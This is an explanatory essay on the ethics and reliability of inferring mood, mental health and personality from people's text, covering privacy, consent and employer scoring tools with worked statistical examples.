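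The largest recent project is the Human Flourishing Geographic Index, which uses a language model to classify about 10 billion tweets from 61 countries. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (Iacus, Porro and Qi, 2026) compares the index with two international surveys on mental well-being, physical health and religion. Agreement varied by subject and tended to be closer where the tweets and the survey questions measured similar things. Iacus and colleagues concluded that the index measures how people express well-being in public, which differs from what surveys measure but complements it.

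*Feeling Left Behind?* (2026), which applies the index to European regions, scores a tweet 1 if it clearly expresses life satisfaction, 0.5 if the expression is moderate or ambiguous, -1 if it expresses the opposite and 0 if it does not mention the subject. If 20 of a region's 1,000 tweets score 1, ten score -1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.01. If more people then tweet about their lives, and both counts double while the total stays at 1,000, the average rises to 0.02 even though nobody has become happier.

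These averages need a new test for each new use. *The ecological framework of population health*, for example, uses the general positivity or negativity of a county's social media as an indicator of public trust. Agreement with a happiness survey would not show that this indicator tracks trust.

### What AI companies report about their users

AI companies can study private conversations on a scale that outside researchers cannot. In October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental health crisis or of emotional reliance on the chatbot. It defined these signs with help from clinicians and measured how often they appeared in conversations.

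| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent was about 1.2 million people. The figures do not measure how many users had a mental illness, or whether ChatGPT had helped or harmed them. OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement could change the estimates considerably.

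Measured rates depend on a detector's errors as well as on how common the signs are:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a detector finds 80 percent of the users who show real signs of suicidal intent and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of everyone else. These error rates are invented. If the detector flags 1.2 million of 800 million users, or 0.15 percent, an analyst who knows the error rates can calculate that about one million users, or 0.125 percent, show real signs. But about 400,000 of the flagged users would be false alarms, and the analyst could not tell from the error rates which ones they were.

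Even the corrected total depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of other users instead of 0.05 percent, the same measured rate would imply only about 500,000 people with real signs. When the signs are this rare, a company has to know its false alarm rate very precisely before it can confidently report even a group figure.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship*, from June 2025, covered a wider range of emotional conversations. Anthropic identified 131,484 conversations, or 2.9 percent of about 4.5 million, in which people sought such things as counselling, coaching, relationship advice or companionship. Companionship and romantic or sexual role-play together accounted for less than 0.5 percent of all conversations. People's language tended to become slightly more positive by the end of these emotional conversations,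 but Anthropic noted that it had measured their words and not their emotional states. The figures cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's, which count users in a week and cover much more serious signs.

Anthropic used a system called Clio to limit what its staff could see. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and the model describes each group. The system discards groups that come from too few accounts, so analysts see general patterns rather than individual chats.

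Software still has to process every conversation, however. Public studies often work the same way. *LLM Use for Mental Health* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label posts about chatbots with the mental health conditions they mentioned, and the researchers then looked for patterns. Mangalik and colleagues gave each active user a weekly depression score before calculating any county average. A promise to publish only averages therefore doesn't cover whether the organisation keeps the individual labels or who can see them. If it stores them with account names, it has a list of predictions about individuals, whatever it publishes.

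### How a small group's average can expose one person

Even if an organisation deletes the individual scores, someone may be able to reconstruct them from the averages. Suppose a team of six has an average mood score of 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. One person leaves, and the average for the remaining five is 3.4. The original scores added up to 6 × 3.0 = 18, and the new ones to 5 × 3.4 = 17. If nobody else's score changed, a manager with both reports and the date of the departure can work out that the person who left had scored 1.0, the lowest possible.

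A common protection is a minimum group size, below which the software shows no result. A minimum of five would not have prevented this leak, because both groups were large enough. A larger minimum makes the calculation less reliable in practice, since more people's scores will have changed between reports. Reporting less often and avoiding reports that differ by only one person also help. *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* (2025) publishes US results only by county or state, and by month or year, partly to protect privacy.

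A group can be large enough to protect privacy but too small to give an accurate average. Averaging five people's scores might hide each person's score, but Mangalik and colleagues needed at least 50 users for a reasonably consistent county estimate.

Suppression means withholding results for groups that are too small. The organisation may also have to withhold other figures, because readers could use them to work out the hidden result. If a department of 20 averages 3.5 and its one visible team of 16 averages 3.75, the hidden team of four must average 2.5. Suppression can also distort research. Brown and Coyne found that the public database of US deaths gave county figures only where a given cause killed at least ten people a year. Small counties therefore entered the heart disease study only if their death rates were high enough.

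Differential privacy adds random noise to a result so that one person's data can make only a limited difference to what anyone sees. It guarantees mathematically that, for any set of possible results, the probability with that person's real data is at most e^ε times the probability with different data for that person. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy.

On a scale from 1 to 5, one person can change the average of a group of n people by at most 4/n. A standard method adds noise with a typical size of 4/n divided by ε. If ε is 1, the noise is about 0.67 points for a team of six, enough to make its average nearly useless, but only 0.0008 points for 5,000 people. Anyone who tried to work out the departed colleague's score from two noisy averages would typically be wrong by more than the full width of the scale.

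Each new report weakens the protection, because people can average out the noise across repeated results. Twelve monthly reports with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of up to 12, which is a very weak guarantee. An organisation therefore has to limit the total ε across all its reports.

### Harm to a whole group

None of these protections prevents harm that comes from the group result. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, gives the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer may then charge a smoker more, whether or not that smoker took part in the study. Similarly, a report that night-shift nurses sound depressed could make a hospital reluctant to hire someone who has worked nights, even if nobody has analysed that person's messages.

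A map of "depressed" neighbourhoods could put off employers or home buyers, affecting even residents who have never posted online. A manager might give less interesting work to a team with a reputation for low morale. The people affected would have no individual score to challenge and might not know the analysis existed. *Unveiling the dynamics of emotions in society*, a study of emotions on Twitter, warns that generalising such findings to all parts of society could further marginalise under-represented groups.

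The label may also be wrong. In the heart disease data, angry language was more than 12 times as common in tweets from Jackson County, Indiana, as in tweets from Clay County, a similar rural county in the same state. Brown and Coyne thought this gap was more likely noise than a real difference between the two communities. Jackson County's death rate from heart disease was 24 percent lower than Clay County's. Publishing Jackson County's anger score could have given 42,000 people a bad reputation because of a few prolific users.

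Places can also lose out if they are excluded from the estimates. Mangalik and colleagues hope that estimates like theirs will help officials direct scarce mental health treatment to where people need it. But averages are unreliable for regions with few social media users, so the researchers had to merge many small counties into larger areas. Eichstaedt and colleagues excluded 1,796 counties, mostly small ones, from the heart disease study. Where data were available, the excluded counties were poorer than those in the study and had higher death rates from heart disease.

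## Why is consent needed if the text is already available?

People who let others read a message have not thereby agreed to let anyone infer their mental health or personality from it. This is the main reason to ask for informed consent. Such consent must be free, specific and revocable, and the person giving it must know what the software will infer and how others will use the result. But philosophers disagree about whether an inference can wrong anyone by itself, and some researchers argue that asking everyone is impractical.

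### The case for not asking

In 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app that scanned public tweets for signs of distress and alerted the writers' followers. Samaritans said that "user privacy is not an issue" because the tweets were public. Rumbold and Wilson's *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (2018) connects this reasoning to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1975 argument that people who leave a private picture where others will see it have waived their right to privacy over it, even if they left it there by accident. The same logic would cover anything a viewer could work out from the picture, such as how happy its owner had been at school. Constellation Research's *If Your Data Is Already 'Public'* quotes a researcher who put it more bluntly, saying "Data is already public" after releasing a large dataset of personal information.

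People also infer each other's moods all the time. Someone who notices that a colleague is dressing differently and seems happier may guess, without asking permission, that the colleague has a new partner. A rule against inferences made without consent could forbid much of ordinary social life. Technology Liberation Front's *The Problem with Paul Ohm's Suggestion to Regulate Inferences to Protect Privacy* (2011) argued that such a rule would also clash with the US Constitution's protection of free speech.

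*Understanding who uses Reddit* (2021), a study of users who said they had bipolar disorder, did not ask those users for consent. It argues that contacting hundreds or thousands of people afterwards is often infeasible, and that current guidelines allow researchers to proceed without consent if they protect users' anonymity. A study limited to volunteers might also miss the people who are most unwell. Di Cara and Haworth (2023), in *The Data Hazards of Mental Health Prediction*, point out that abandoning such research could also deprive some people of its benefits.

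### Did the writer disclose it?

Rumbold and Wilson reply that people can waive a right only on purpose. Someone who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in a car has not given the car away. People who cannot help hearing their neighbours argue should still not try to catch the details or repeat them.

Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA profile online to encourage others to donate theirs to research. She does not realise that a specialist could use it to discover her rare genetic disorder, which she wants to keep private. A researcher identifies the disorder from her profile and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson conclude that the researcher violated her right to privacy, because she chose to publish her DNA profile but not her diagnosis.

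Text can reveal more than its writer intended. A person who posts about loneliness and hospital visits has disclosed those things, but Eichstaedt and colleagues' model combined such words with many others to predict depression. Most people do not know which combinations of words matter, so they cannot choose whether to reveal what a model could predict. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* similarly argues that individuals cannot anticipate every inference from their data.

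Rumbold and Wilson limit the duty to information that the person would probably want to keep private. It covers Annabel's diagnosis but not the colour of her eyes. Other moral reasons can outweigh privacy, for example when someone tells the family about a sister's job loss so that they can support her.

They also exclude judgements of character, because other people decide whether someone is wise or morally upstanding. On this view, using software to infer depression from someone's posts might infringe their privacy, but using it to infer that they are unconscientious might not. That seems too permissive about personality software. People can choose whether to share their score on a conscientiousness questionnaire, and a low estimate of that score could lose them a job.

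### Can an inference wrong someone before anyone uses it?

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, argues that anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating a right to privacy. Suppose Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, and Tom concludes that Smith's kidneys have failed. Smith may not know that dialysis implies this, and may not want Tom to know, but Tom has only reasoned from what Smith told him.

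Mainz sees no difference when a computer draws the conclusion. In his example, Jones often tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data and finds that owners of that truck usually vote Republican. If it were wrong to infer that Jones probably votes Republican, and Tim knew he could not help inferring it, he would have to cover his ears whenever Jones mentioned the truck. Mainz accepts that people can misuse an inference, for instance to manipulate voters, but holds that merely making it violates nobody's privacy. He also acknowledges the opposing view that inferring a secret statistically is no different from discovering it with an X-ray device.

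Mainz's principle covers only legitimately obtained information. Mainz says that if Tom had asked about the dialysis because he knew that Smith did not understand what the answer would reveal, Tom might have obtained the information by deception. An online quiz that claims to be entertainment but exists to collect personality data could also obtain that data by deception.

The argument works best for thoughts, which people cannot easily control. An organisation, however, chooses to run software on messages, usually because it intends to act on the results, and the software leaves a record that staff can search, sell or leak. Mainz could reply that any wrong lies in what the organisation does with the record. But the writer usually cannot see this happening, so consent protects the writer only if it comes before the analysis.

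### The setting in which someone shared the text

In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, information remains subject to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. Those norms depend on the type of information, who it is about, who sends and receives it, and the terms of sharing, such as confidentiality.

Suppose someone tells a friend, "I haven't slept properly in weeks." The friend might reasonably mention it to the person's partner, but telling the person's employer would break the understanding between the friends, even if the words were identical. If the person said it to a doctor, both would expect it to go into the medical record.

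In *Psychologists are mining social media posts for mental health research* (Reynolds, 2020), the health researcher Sarah Knowles compares social media to a coffee shop, where friends may discuss their health in public but strangers know they shouldn't eavesdrop and use what they hear. Reynolds also interviewed Martin, who had used Twitter to talk to others with poor mental health when he was afraid of losing his job. He told them things he told nobody else, and he did not want researchers to collect what he had written.

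Someone who accepts that a stranger may read one post has not necessarily agreed to have a lasting psychological profile made of them. A stranger who overhears one conversation soon forgets it, whereas software can analyse years of posts by thousands of people, and its owner can keep the posts and analyse them again when a better model appears.

A weakness of the theory is that norms change. If employers or platforms analyse messages for long enough, people may come to see this intrusive practice as normal. Ploug (2023), in *People Should Have a Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling*, therefore defends a right not to be profiled by AI from public data without explicit informed consent. Ploug argues for protecting personal data because of the dangers of social control and stigma.

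In *Should People Have a Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling*, Holm (2023) raised two objections to such a right. People may sometimes prefer that those who try to control them rely on accurate predictions, and a right that people can waive may burden them unfairly. For example, if most loan applicants agreed to profiling, a lender might suspect the others of hiding something. Ploug rejects both objections, but the example shows why a right to refuse gives people little protection if refusing counts against them.

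### Exposure and mislabelling

An inference made without consent can wrong a person by exposing something private if it is accurate, or by attaching a false label if it is not. Di Cara and Haworth write that predictions about people who never agreed could be problematic "whether the models are accurate or not".

Better accuracy reduces mislabelling but increases exposure. Suppose an employer secretly screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom are depressed, with tools of increasing accuracy.

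| Sensitivity and specificity | Depressed people exposed | Healthy people labelled depressed | Depressed people labelled healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 | 270 | 30 |
| 95% | 95 | 45 | 5 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A tool that detected depression with perfect accuracy would still expose every depressed person whose text it analyzed. A company that responds to a privacy complaint by promising a more accurate model therefore hasn't addressed the complaint.

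People can object to an inference even if they consider it accurate. In 2018 the Pew Research Center asked 963 American adults with Facebook accounts to look at the list of interests and traits Facebook had assigned to them. About 59 percent said the list described them accurately, but 51 percent were uncomfortable that Facebook had made it. Nearly three-quarters had not known the list existed.

Someone who consents to an analysis can still be mislabelled, and may be unable to disprove the result. Nobody can verify a prediction about future behaviour at the time they use it to make a decision (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018). For example, an applicant who is predicted to become depressed next year cannot show today that the prediction is false.

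In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) warn against assuming that AI can infer "everything from everything". They define "conceptual overfitting" as forcing a complex concept to fit convenient data that represent it poorly, as when researchers treat following a support organisation as evidence of schizophrenia. Such weak evidence is a reason to doubt a label, but the label can still harm someone whose manager believes it.

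### Knowing what the software will infer

People need to know what an organisation will infer as well as which data it will use. Users learn very little from "We analyse your posts to improve our service", but they can accept or refuse a specific request such as "We will use your posts to estimate whether you are depressed, and show the result to your insurer". They also need to know how often the result is likely to be wrong.

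Facebook's emotional-contagion experiment shows how far clicking "agree" can fall short of meaningful consent. Skorburg and Friesen (2020), in *Ethical issues in text mining for mental health*, describe how researchers changed the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users in 2012. LIWC was used to classify posts as positive or negative, and Facebook then showed some users slightly fewer of one kind. Users who saw fewer negative posts tended to write more positively, and those who saw fewer positive posts tended to write more negatively. The effects were very small, and they were changes in wording, which Kross and colleagues found may not reflect how Facebook users feel.

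The users did not know about the experiment. The paper, published in 2014, said they had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy. Facebook's terms of service were about 6,700 words long and would have taken the average reader over half an hour to read, but people typically spend about half a minute on such terms. Journalists later found that Facebook had added "research" to the policy's list of uses only after the experiment. The experiment also tried to influence people's emotions, not just infer them.

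### A real option to refuse

Consent is freely given only if people can refuse without a serious penalty. Employees may feel they have no real choice when their employer asks, and customers can feel similar pressure if refusing means paying more.

In November 2016 the British insurer Admiral planned to offer young drivers a car insurance discount if they let it analyse their Facebook posts and likes. It would have looked for signs of conscientiousness, such as short, concrete sentences and arrangements to meet friends at an exact time. Frequent exclamation marks might have counted as a sign of overconfidence. Facebook blocked the plan just before launch because its rules barred companies from using its data to decide eligibility.

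Admiral's scheme was voluntary, and the company said it would not raise anyone's price. But anyone who refused would miss the discount, which matters most to people with little money. Few applicants would have guessed that punctuation could affect their premium. The evidence was also weak, since even the newer language models that Marengo and colleagues tested estimated conscientiousness poorly from Facebook posts.

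*A computational linguistic study of personal recovery in bipolar disorder* (2019) says its researchers will not release methods for classifying people's mental health, because health insurers could use them on applicants' social media profiles.

### Withdrawal and limits on reuse

People should be able to withdraw their consent. Mainz suggests that someone who withdraws consent from a company such as Google usually wants it to stop making new inferences, and that the inferences it has already made do not become violations. But an old depression score can still affect the person if the company keeps it, so withdrawal needs to cover stored scores as well as the original text. A company may be unable to remove one person's influence from a model it has already trained, so it should explain this before asking for consent.

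Monitoring that continues for years also complicates consent. Vale (2026), in *Building the Moral Infrastructure of Mental Health AI*, asks whether people can meaningfully consent to continuous, passive monitoring. Someone who installs an app while well may feel differently about it during a crisis, or may forget that it is running. Regular reminders and requests to renew consent would help, although people may accept those without reading them too.

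Consent to one use does not cover every later use. *Examining the Role of Mood Patterns in Predicting Self-Reported Depressive symptoms* (2020) says people should know whether they are agreeing only to research or also to possible clinical use. Text is especially tempting to reuse for purposes other than the one the person gave it for, because anyone who holds it can analyse it again and combine it with other data.

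In January 2022, Politico reported that Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text message, had shared anonymised conversation data with Loris, a company that had ties to the charity and made software for customer-service staff. Crisis Text Line said it had removed identifying details and that users had accepted terms disclosing the arrangement. It ended the sharing within days and asked Loris to delete the data.

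The main objection is that Loris used the words of people seeking help in a crisis to improve a commercial product. This objection applies even if the anonymisation worked and Loris neither exposed nor mislabelled anyone. People in crisis are also unlikely to study the terms of service before asking for help.

The same question now applies to chatbot conversations, on a larger scale. In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to personalise their posts and advertisements. Someone who chatted about hiking, for example, might see advertisements for boots. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Elsewhere, users could adjust their advertising settings, but the only way to avoid having their conversations used like this was not to use the assistant.

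Meta said that it would not use conversations about sensitive subjects, including health, to choose advertisements. That removes the most obvious danger, but sensitive conversations are hard to separate from ordinary ones. Someone who asks for films to watch at three in the morning, meals for one and ways to fill an empty weekend has not mentioned health, but the requests together might suggest loneliness. That person may not have expected to reveal anything to an advertiser by asking for help choosing a film.

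### The person who never agreed

A conversation usually contains the words of someone who has not consented. The adolescents in Ding and colleagues' study agreed to donate their Instagram archives, but other people had written most of the messages. Friends had written about their own worries and suicidal thoughts without knowing that researchers might use a model to analyze their messages.

Mainz argues that inferences about third parties are part of normal life. If a group of friends is open about its politics, people will guess the views of the one member who says nothing, and Mainz does not think this violates that person's privacy. But software can make such guesses about millions of people who cannot see or correct the results. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* warns that data about other people can support sensitive inferences about someone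 who has revealed nothing.

One person's consent to help train a model can also affect strangers. If a thousand volunteers agree to help train a depression model, their consent doesn't cover the next person whose posts someone feeds into it. In *Predictive Privacy*, Mühlhoff (2021) calls the step from statistics about the people in a dataset to a claim about one individual the "prediction gap".

Asking everyone in a group chat for consent may be impossible. A tool can instead analyse only the consenting person's messages, make no inferences about anyone else and avoid storing the others' words. But some messages, such as "me too", mean little without the message before them. If the tool needs the surrounding messages, it could process them on the user's phone and discard them afterwards. The other people would still not have consented, but this would greatly reduce what anyone could learn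 about them.

### A private journal and the same entries passed on

Suppose a woman keeps a diary in an app that estimates her mood each evening. She turned the feature on, only she sees the results, and she can delete them. When the app labels a sarcastic entry "very sad", she knows it is wrong and ignores it. The estimates may help her notice that she feels worse in weeks when she works late.

If the company then sells the estimates to an advertiser or an insurer, it goes beyond what she agreed to, which was tracking her own mood. The text, the model and its error rate are the same, but the buyer doesn't know about her sarcasm and may act against her interests. She can no longer correct the mistake, because she doesn't know that anyone has seen it.

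Consent makes the app's analysis permissible, but the private version still has risks. A person may trust an inaccurate estimate over their own judgement, or a controlling partner may look at the phone.

### What do people say they accept?

Surveys and interviews suggest that people's views depend heavily on who does the analysis and why. Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users for a 2018 study. Few had known that researchers could use their public tweets, and most thought researchers should ask first. In 2016, Jude Mikal and colleagues held five focus groups with 26 Twitter users, some of whom had a history of depression. The participants were fairly positive about using tweets to monitor depression across the population, as long as researchers reported only aggregate results.

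In 2019, Elizabeth Ford and colleagues surveyed 183 people, 62 percent of whom had experienced depression. Reynolds reports that people in a survey from that year could see the value of detecting mental illness from social media but did not trust the platforms with their information. Sarah-Louise Kelly, a writer who had blogged about her depression for years, told Reynolds she resented that researchers might have used her posts without contacting her, and asked, "Where's the gain for me and my community?"

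More recent work suggests that many chatbot users misunderstand how private their conversations are. For a 2025 study, Jabari Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans about using general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Some wrongly believed that the laws protecting conversations with a licensed therapist also protected their chats. Participants also tended to see emotional disclosures as less sensitive than financial or location data. Continued use of a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that people accept what its maker does with their words.

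Most of these studies are small, and people who volunteer to discuss privacy may care about it more than others do. Attitudes also cannot determine whether a practice is right, but they help establish what writers reasonably expect, which matters both to Rumbold and Wilson's account and to contextual integrity.

### When research can go ahead without individual consent

Consent is only one of the ethical problems in this research. In *A Taxonomy of Ethical Tensions in Inferring Mental Health States*, Chancellor, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) identify three areas of tension. The first is oversight, because ethics committees' rules often do not fit social media research. The second is the validity of the data and models. The third is how the research could affect people, including the risk that unaccountable organisations will misuse it.

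The taxonomy shows why a signed consent form is not enough. A study might obtain everyone's consent and still train a model on misleading labels, or publish a tool that an insurer could use on strangers. Research on public posts may not undergo ethical review at all. Skorburg and Friesen explain that US committees typically exempt it on the grounds that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in those posts, even when researchers use them to create new medical information, such as a suicide-risk score.

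Skorburg and Friesen think researchers can sometimes use people's text without asking all of them. If a short project used text without identifying details to develop a tool and then deleted the text, the risk to each person would be low, and contacting them all could be a disproportionate burden. Consent matters more when the data are especially sensitive, when researchers will keep them for a long time, or when nobody yet knows how others will use the results. Removing names may not be enough to protect people, because someone could find the writer of a quoted post by pasting it into a search engine.

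Asking for consent is also more feasible than people who raise the practical objection suggest. In *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes*, De Choudhury (2025) recommends building datasets from people who knowingly donate their posts and clinical information. Di Cara and Haworth work with participants in a long-running study of people born around Bristol in the early 1990s, who have agreed to let researchers compare their tweets with years of mental health questionnaires. To protect people outside the study, they suggest sharing models only with verified researchers, or designing models that need information only the user can provide, so that they would not work on a stranger's posts without that person's help.

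## Should employers score applicants or staff from their words?

Employers have little reason to score people's personality or mood from their CVs, emails or chats. Such scores would usually predict job performance barely better than chance, and applicants and staff can't easily refuse to be scored. Scoring a written exercise that resembles the job is more defensible if applicants know they are being scored and the employer has checked the scores against later performance.

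### What employers can buy

Some products estimate an applicant's personality without a questionnaire. The American company Crystal uses DISC, which describes people by their dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. According to Crystal's *Our Technology*, the software uses public information such as job titles, skills and industries. The job title "nurse" raises a person's steadiness score and lowers their dominance score, while "chief operating officer" does the reverse. Crystal's *Elevate talent acquisition with personality data* offers recruiters "role compatibility in a matter of seconds". A nurse who applies to run a hospital ward might therefore seem too timid because of a job title the recruiter could already see.

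Crystal claims about 85 percent accuracy, measured against self-assessments and peer assessments, but does not explain what counts as a correct prediction.

Humantic AI estimates personality from a CV, a LinkedIn profile or other text. The company says a psychologist compared its predictions with the observed behaviour of 120 people and found an average correlation of 0.71 across 16 factors. That would be unusually high, since even a close friend's ratings usually match self-ratings less closely. The company does not explain how the psychologist observed the behaviour. It also says it uses no "social data", but it advertises a service that can produce a profile from a Twitter handle or just an email address. Newer products, such as Thorsten-4, also analyse interview transcripts.

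Other software scores existing staff. AGAT Software's *AI Sentiment Analysis* says companies can use employees' messages to learn how they feel, reduce staff turnover and "manage the negative behavior of employees". AGAT Software's *AGI x HiBob Integration Datasheet* (2023) describes a version that analyses meetings, chats and emails, then files a report in each employee's confidential folder. Each report is a prediction about one person, and AGAT says it reflects how that employee "genuinely" feels. That is a strong claim, given that Hayashi and colleagues' estimates of some employees' happiness were no better than guesses.

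Teramind, which makes employee-monitoring software, sells a similar tool. *Sentiment Analysis*, a listing by the reseller SoftwareOne, says the tool detects moods in emails, chats and calls to help identify dissatisfied staff and insider threats. An employer could therefore respond to an employee's gloomy week by offering help or by opening a security investigation.

A company can also build such a system itself. The automation platform n8n hosts a template that sends public Slack messages, working hours and task records to an OpenAI model, which predicts each employee's "Stress Level". The template replaces employee IDs with hashes, strings of characters that a formula calculates from the IDs. But the same ID normally gives the same hash, so anyone with the formula and a staff list could match scores to names.

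Employers often score job applicants automatically before the applicants have any contact with a person. *How are employers automating their recruitment processes?*, from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reports that employers use automated scoring to rank written applications and CVs, mainly for graduate jobs and jobs with many applicants.

### From words to traits to performance

An employer might want a conscientiousness score because conscientious people tend to do somewhat better at work. That reasoning holds only if the text predicts the trait and the trait predicts performance.

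Suppose the text score correlates with the trait at 0.3, and the trait correlates with performance at 0.2. Someone whose text score is 1 SD above average will then be about 0.3 SD above average on the trait. Each SD of the trait goes with 0.2 SD of performance, so we expect that person to perform 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 SD above average. If the text is related to performance only through the trait, the general rule is:

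r(text, performance) = r(text, trait) × r(trait, performance)

A correlation of 0.06 accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in performance. An employer who used the score to choose between two random applicants would pick the better worker about 52 percent of the time.

These figures are realistic and perhaps generous. In *Machine learning in recruiting*, Grunenberg, Peters and colleagues (2024) studied 8,313 students who had signed up with an Australian recruitment platform. They trained models to predict the students' Big Five questionnaire scores. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.24 for CVs and 0.18 for a short written answer. Recruiters had done worse in earlier studies, judging only extraversion from CVs more accurately than chance. Grunenberg and colleagues still advised against using the models to make final hiring decisions.

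*Big five personality traits and performance* (2021) combined 54 meta-analyses and found that conscientiousness correlated with job performance at 0.20. The other four traits had weaker relations with performance overall. The link between traits and performance may be weaker still in real hiring, because applicants want to make a good impression. *Personality test validity differs between low-stakes and high-stakes employment settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025) found that personality tests predicted performance at 0.13 when people were applying for jobs and at 0.17 when less depended on the result.

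Researchers disagree about how much faking matters. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, estimated that tests keep 64 to 72 percent of their predictive power when people are trying to impress. Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm (2022), in *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection*, found no difference in predictive power between applicants and existing staff. However, only about 12 percent of the studies they reviewed tested real applicants and later measured their performance, which is the evidence an employer needs.

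| Text and trait | Trait and performance | Text and performance | Better worker chosen from two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 52% |
| 0.24 (CVs) | 0.13 (job applicants) | 0.03 | 51% |
| 1.00 (perfect prediction of the trait) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 56% |

A better language model would not solve the problem. As the last row shows, even if software could read conscientiousness perfectly from a CV, an employer relying on that score would choose the better of two workers only 56 percent of the time, because job performance depends on many other things.

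A small advantage might be worth having for an employer that hires thousands of people, but better methods are available. Hiring the top tenth of applicants by a score that correlates at 0.06 with job performance would raise average performance by about 0.1 SD compared with choosing at random. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues revised the standard estimates in 2022 and ranked structured interviews, which ask every applicant the same job-related questions, highest, with a correlation of about 0.42. Hiring the top tenth by that method would raise average performance by about 0.7 SD.

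Few employers could confirm that a score works if its correlation with job performance is 0.06. They would need scores and performance records for almost 2,200 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a weak relation. A company that hired 50 people a year would need more than 40 years to collect that data.

The multiplication rule can also be wrong, because text may be related to performance in ways that don't involve the measured trait. In Grunenberg's study, questionnaire scores for conscientiousness had a correlation of only 0.10 with interest in finance jobs. If the CV scores were related to that interest only through the questionnaire trait, their correlation with it should have been about 0.02, but it was 0.34. Grunenberg and colleagues suggest that the CV scores may contain less random error than the questionnaire and more information relevant to work. The model may also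 have learned to treat a finance student's CV as a sign of conscientiousness.

A text score could therefore predict performance better than 0.06, for example by picking up relevant experience. It could also do worse. The employer would have to test the score against performance directly, and a good result would not show that the software had measured personality.

### One applicant, several scores

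An applicant's personality does not depend on the format of their CV, so their personality scores should not either. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) checked whether scores from Crystal and Humantic AI changed with the format. Between November 2020 and September 2021, they submitted CVs and profiles from 94 technical graduate students at New York University and compared each person's scores under different conditions. Tests used to make decisions about individuals are commonly expected to show a correlation of at least 0.90 between such scores, and preferably 0.95. The ranges below cover the different traits.

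| Comparison | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| The same CV a month later | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| The same CV in another file format | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| A CV and a LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.71 |
| A LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Crystal gave the same CV identical scores a month later, but changing the file format could double or halve a person's steadiness score. Some students had probably updated their LinkedIn profiles between tests, which may explain part of the change in the last row. Those updates cannot explain the gap between Crystal's scores for CVs and LinkedIn profiles, because the researchers submitted both on the same day.

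Humantic AI's scores for CVs and LinkedIn profiles agreed more than they should have, because the software also used information from the linked profile when a CV contained a LinkedIn link. Among the 27 students whose CVs did not mention LinkedIn, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from -0.31 to 0.30. Rhea and colleagues also found that they could change the score for someone's LinkedIn profile by submitting a linked CV containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial". The company's opt-out form did not appear to work.

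The audit did not compare the scores with questionnaires or job performance, but scores that change this much are not a sound basis for decisions about individuals. Both companies may have improved their products since 2021, so a buyer should ask them to repeat these tests on the current versions. Rhea and colleagues also noted that the publisher of DiSC, one version of the framework, warns employers not to use it to screen applicants.

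More recent tests found similar problems in software that scores how well a CV matches a job. The campaign group Privacy International tested free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026 for *Humanless Resources?* (2026). Two staff members applied for jobs that matched their real backgrounds, one as a legal officer and one as a technologist. They created ten identical listings for each job and sent the same CV to all ten, then also sent ten copies to a single listing (Privacy International, *Technical Annex*, 2026).

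Both platforms gave different scores to identical CVs. Privacy International had set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6 out of 10 and to select those who scored between 6 and 9 for an interview. The scores varied enough to move the same candidate from one group to the other. If an applicant's score averaged 6.5 but varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the software would reject that applicant about 31 percent of the time.

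The testers also had ChatGPT write CVs from the job advertisement and their employment history. These CVs left out the names of employers and universities, but both platforms scored them higher than the ones the testers had written themselves. Talenteria (2026) replied that its software does not deliberately favour AI-written CVs, but that a CV tailored to the advertisement may score better because it contains more matching terms. Averaging several scores for each CV would not remove this preference.

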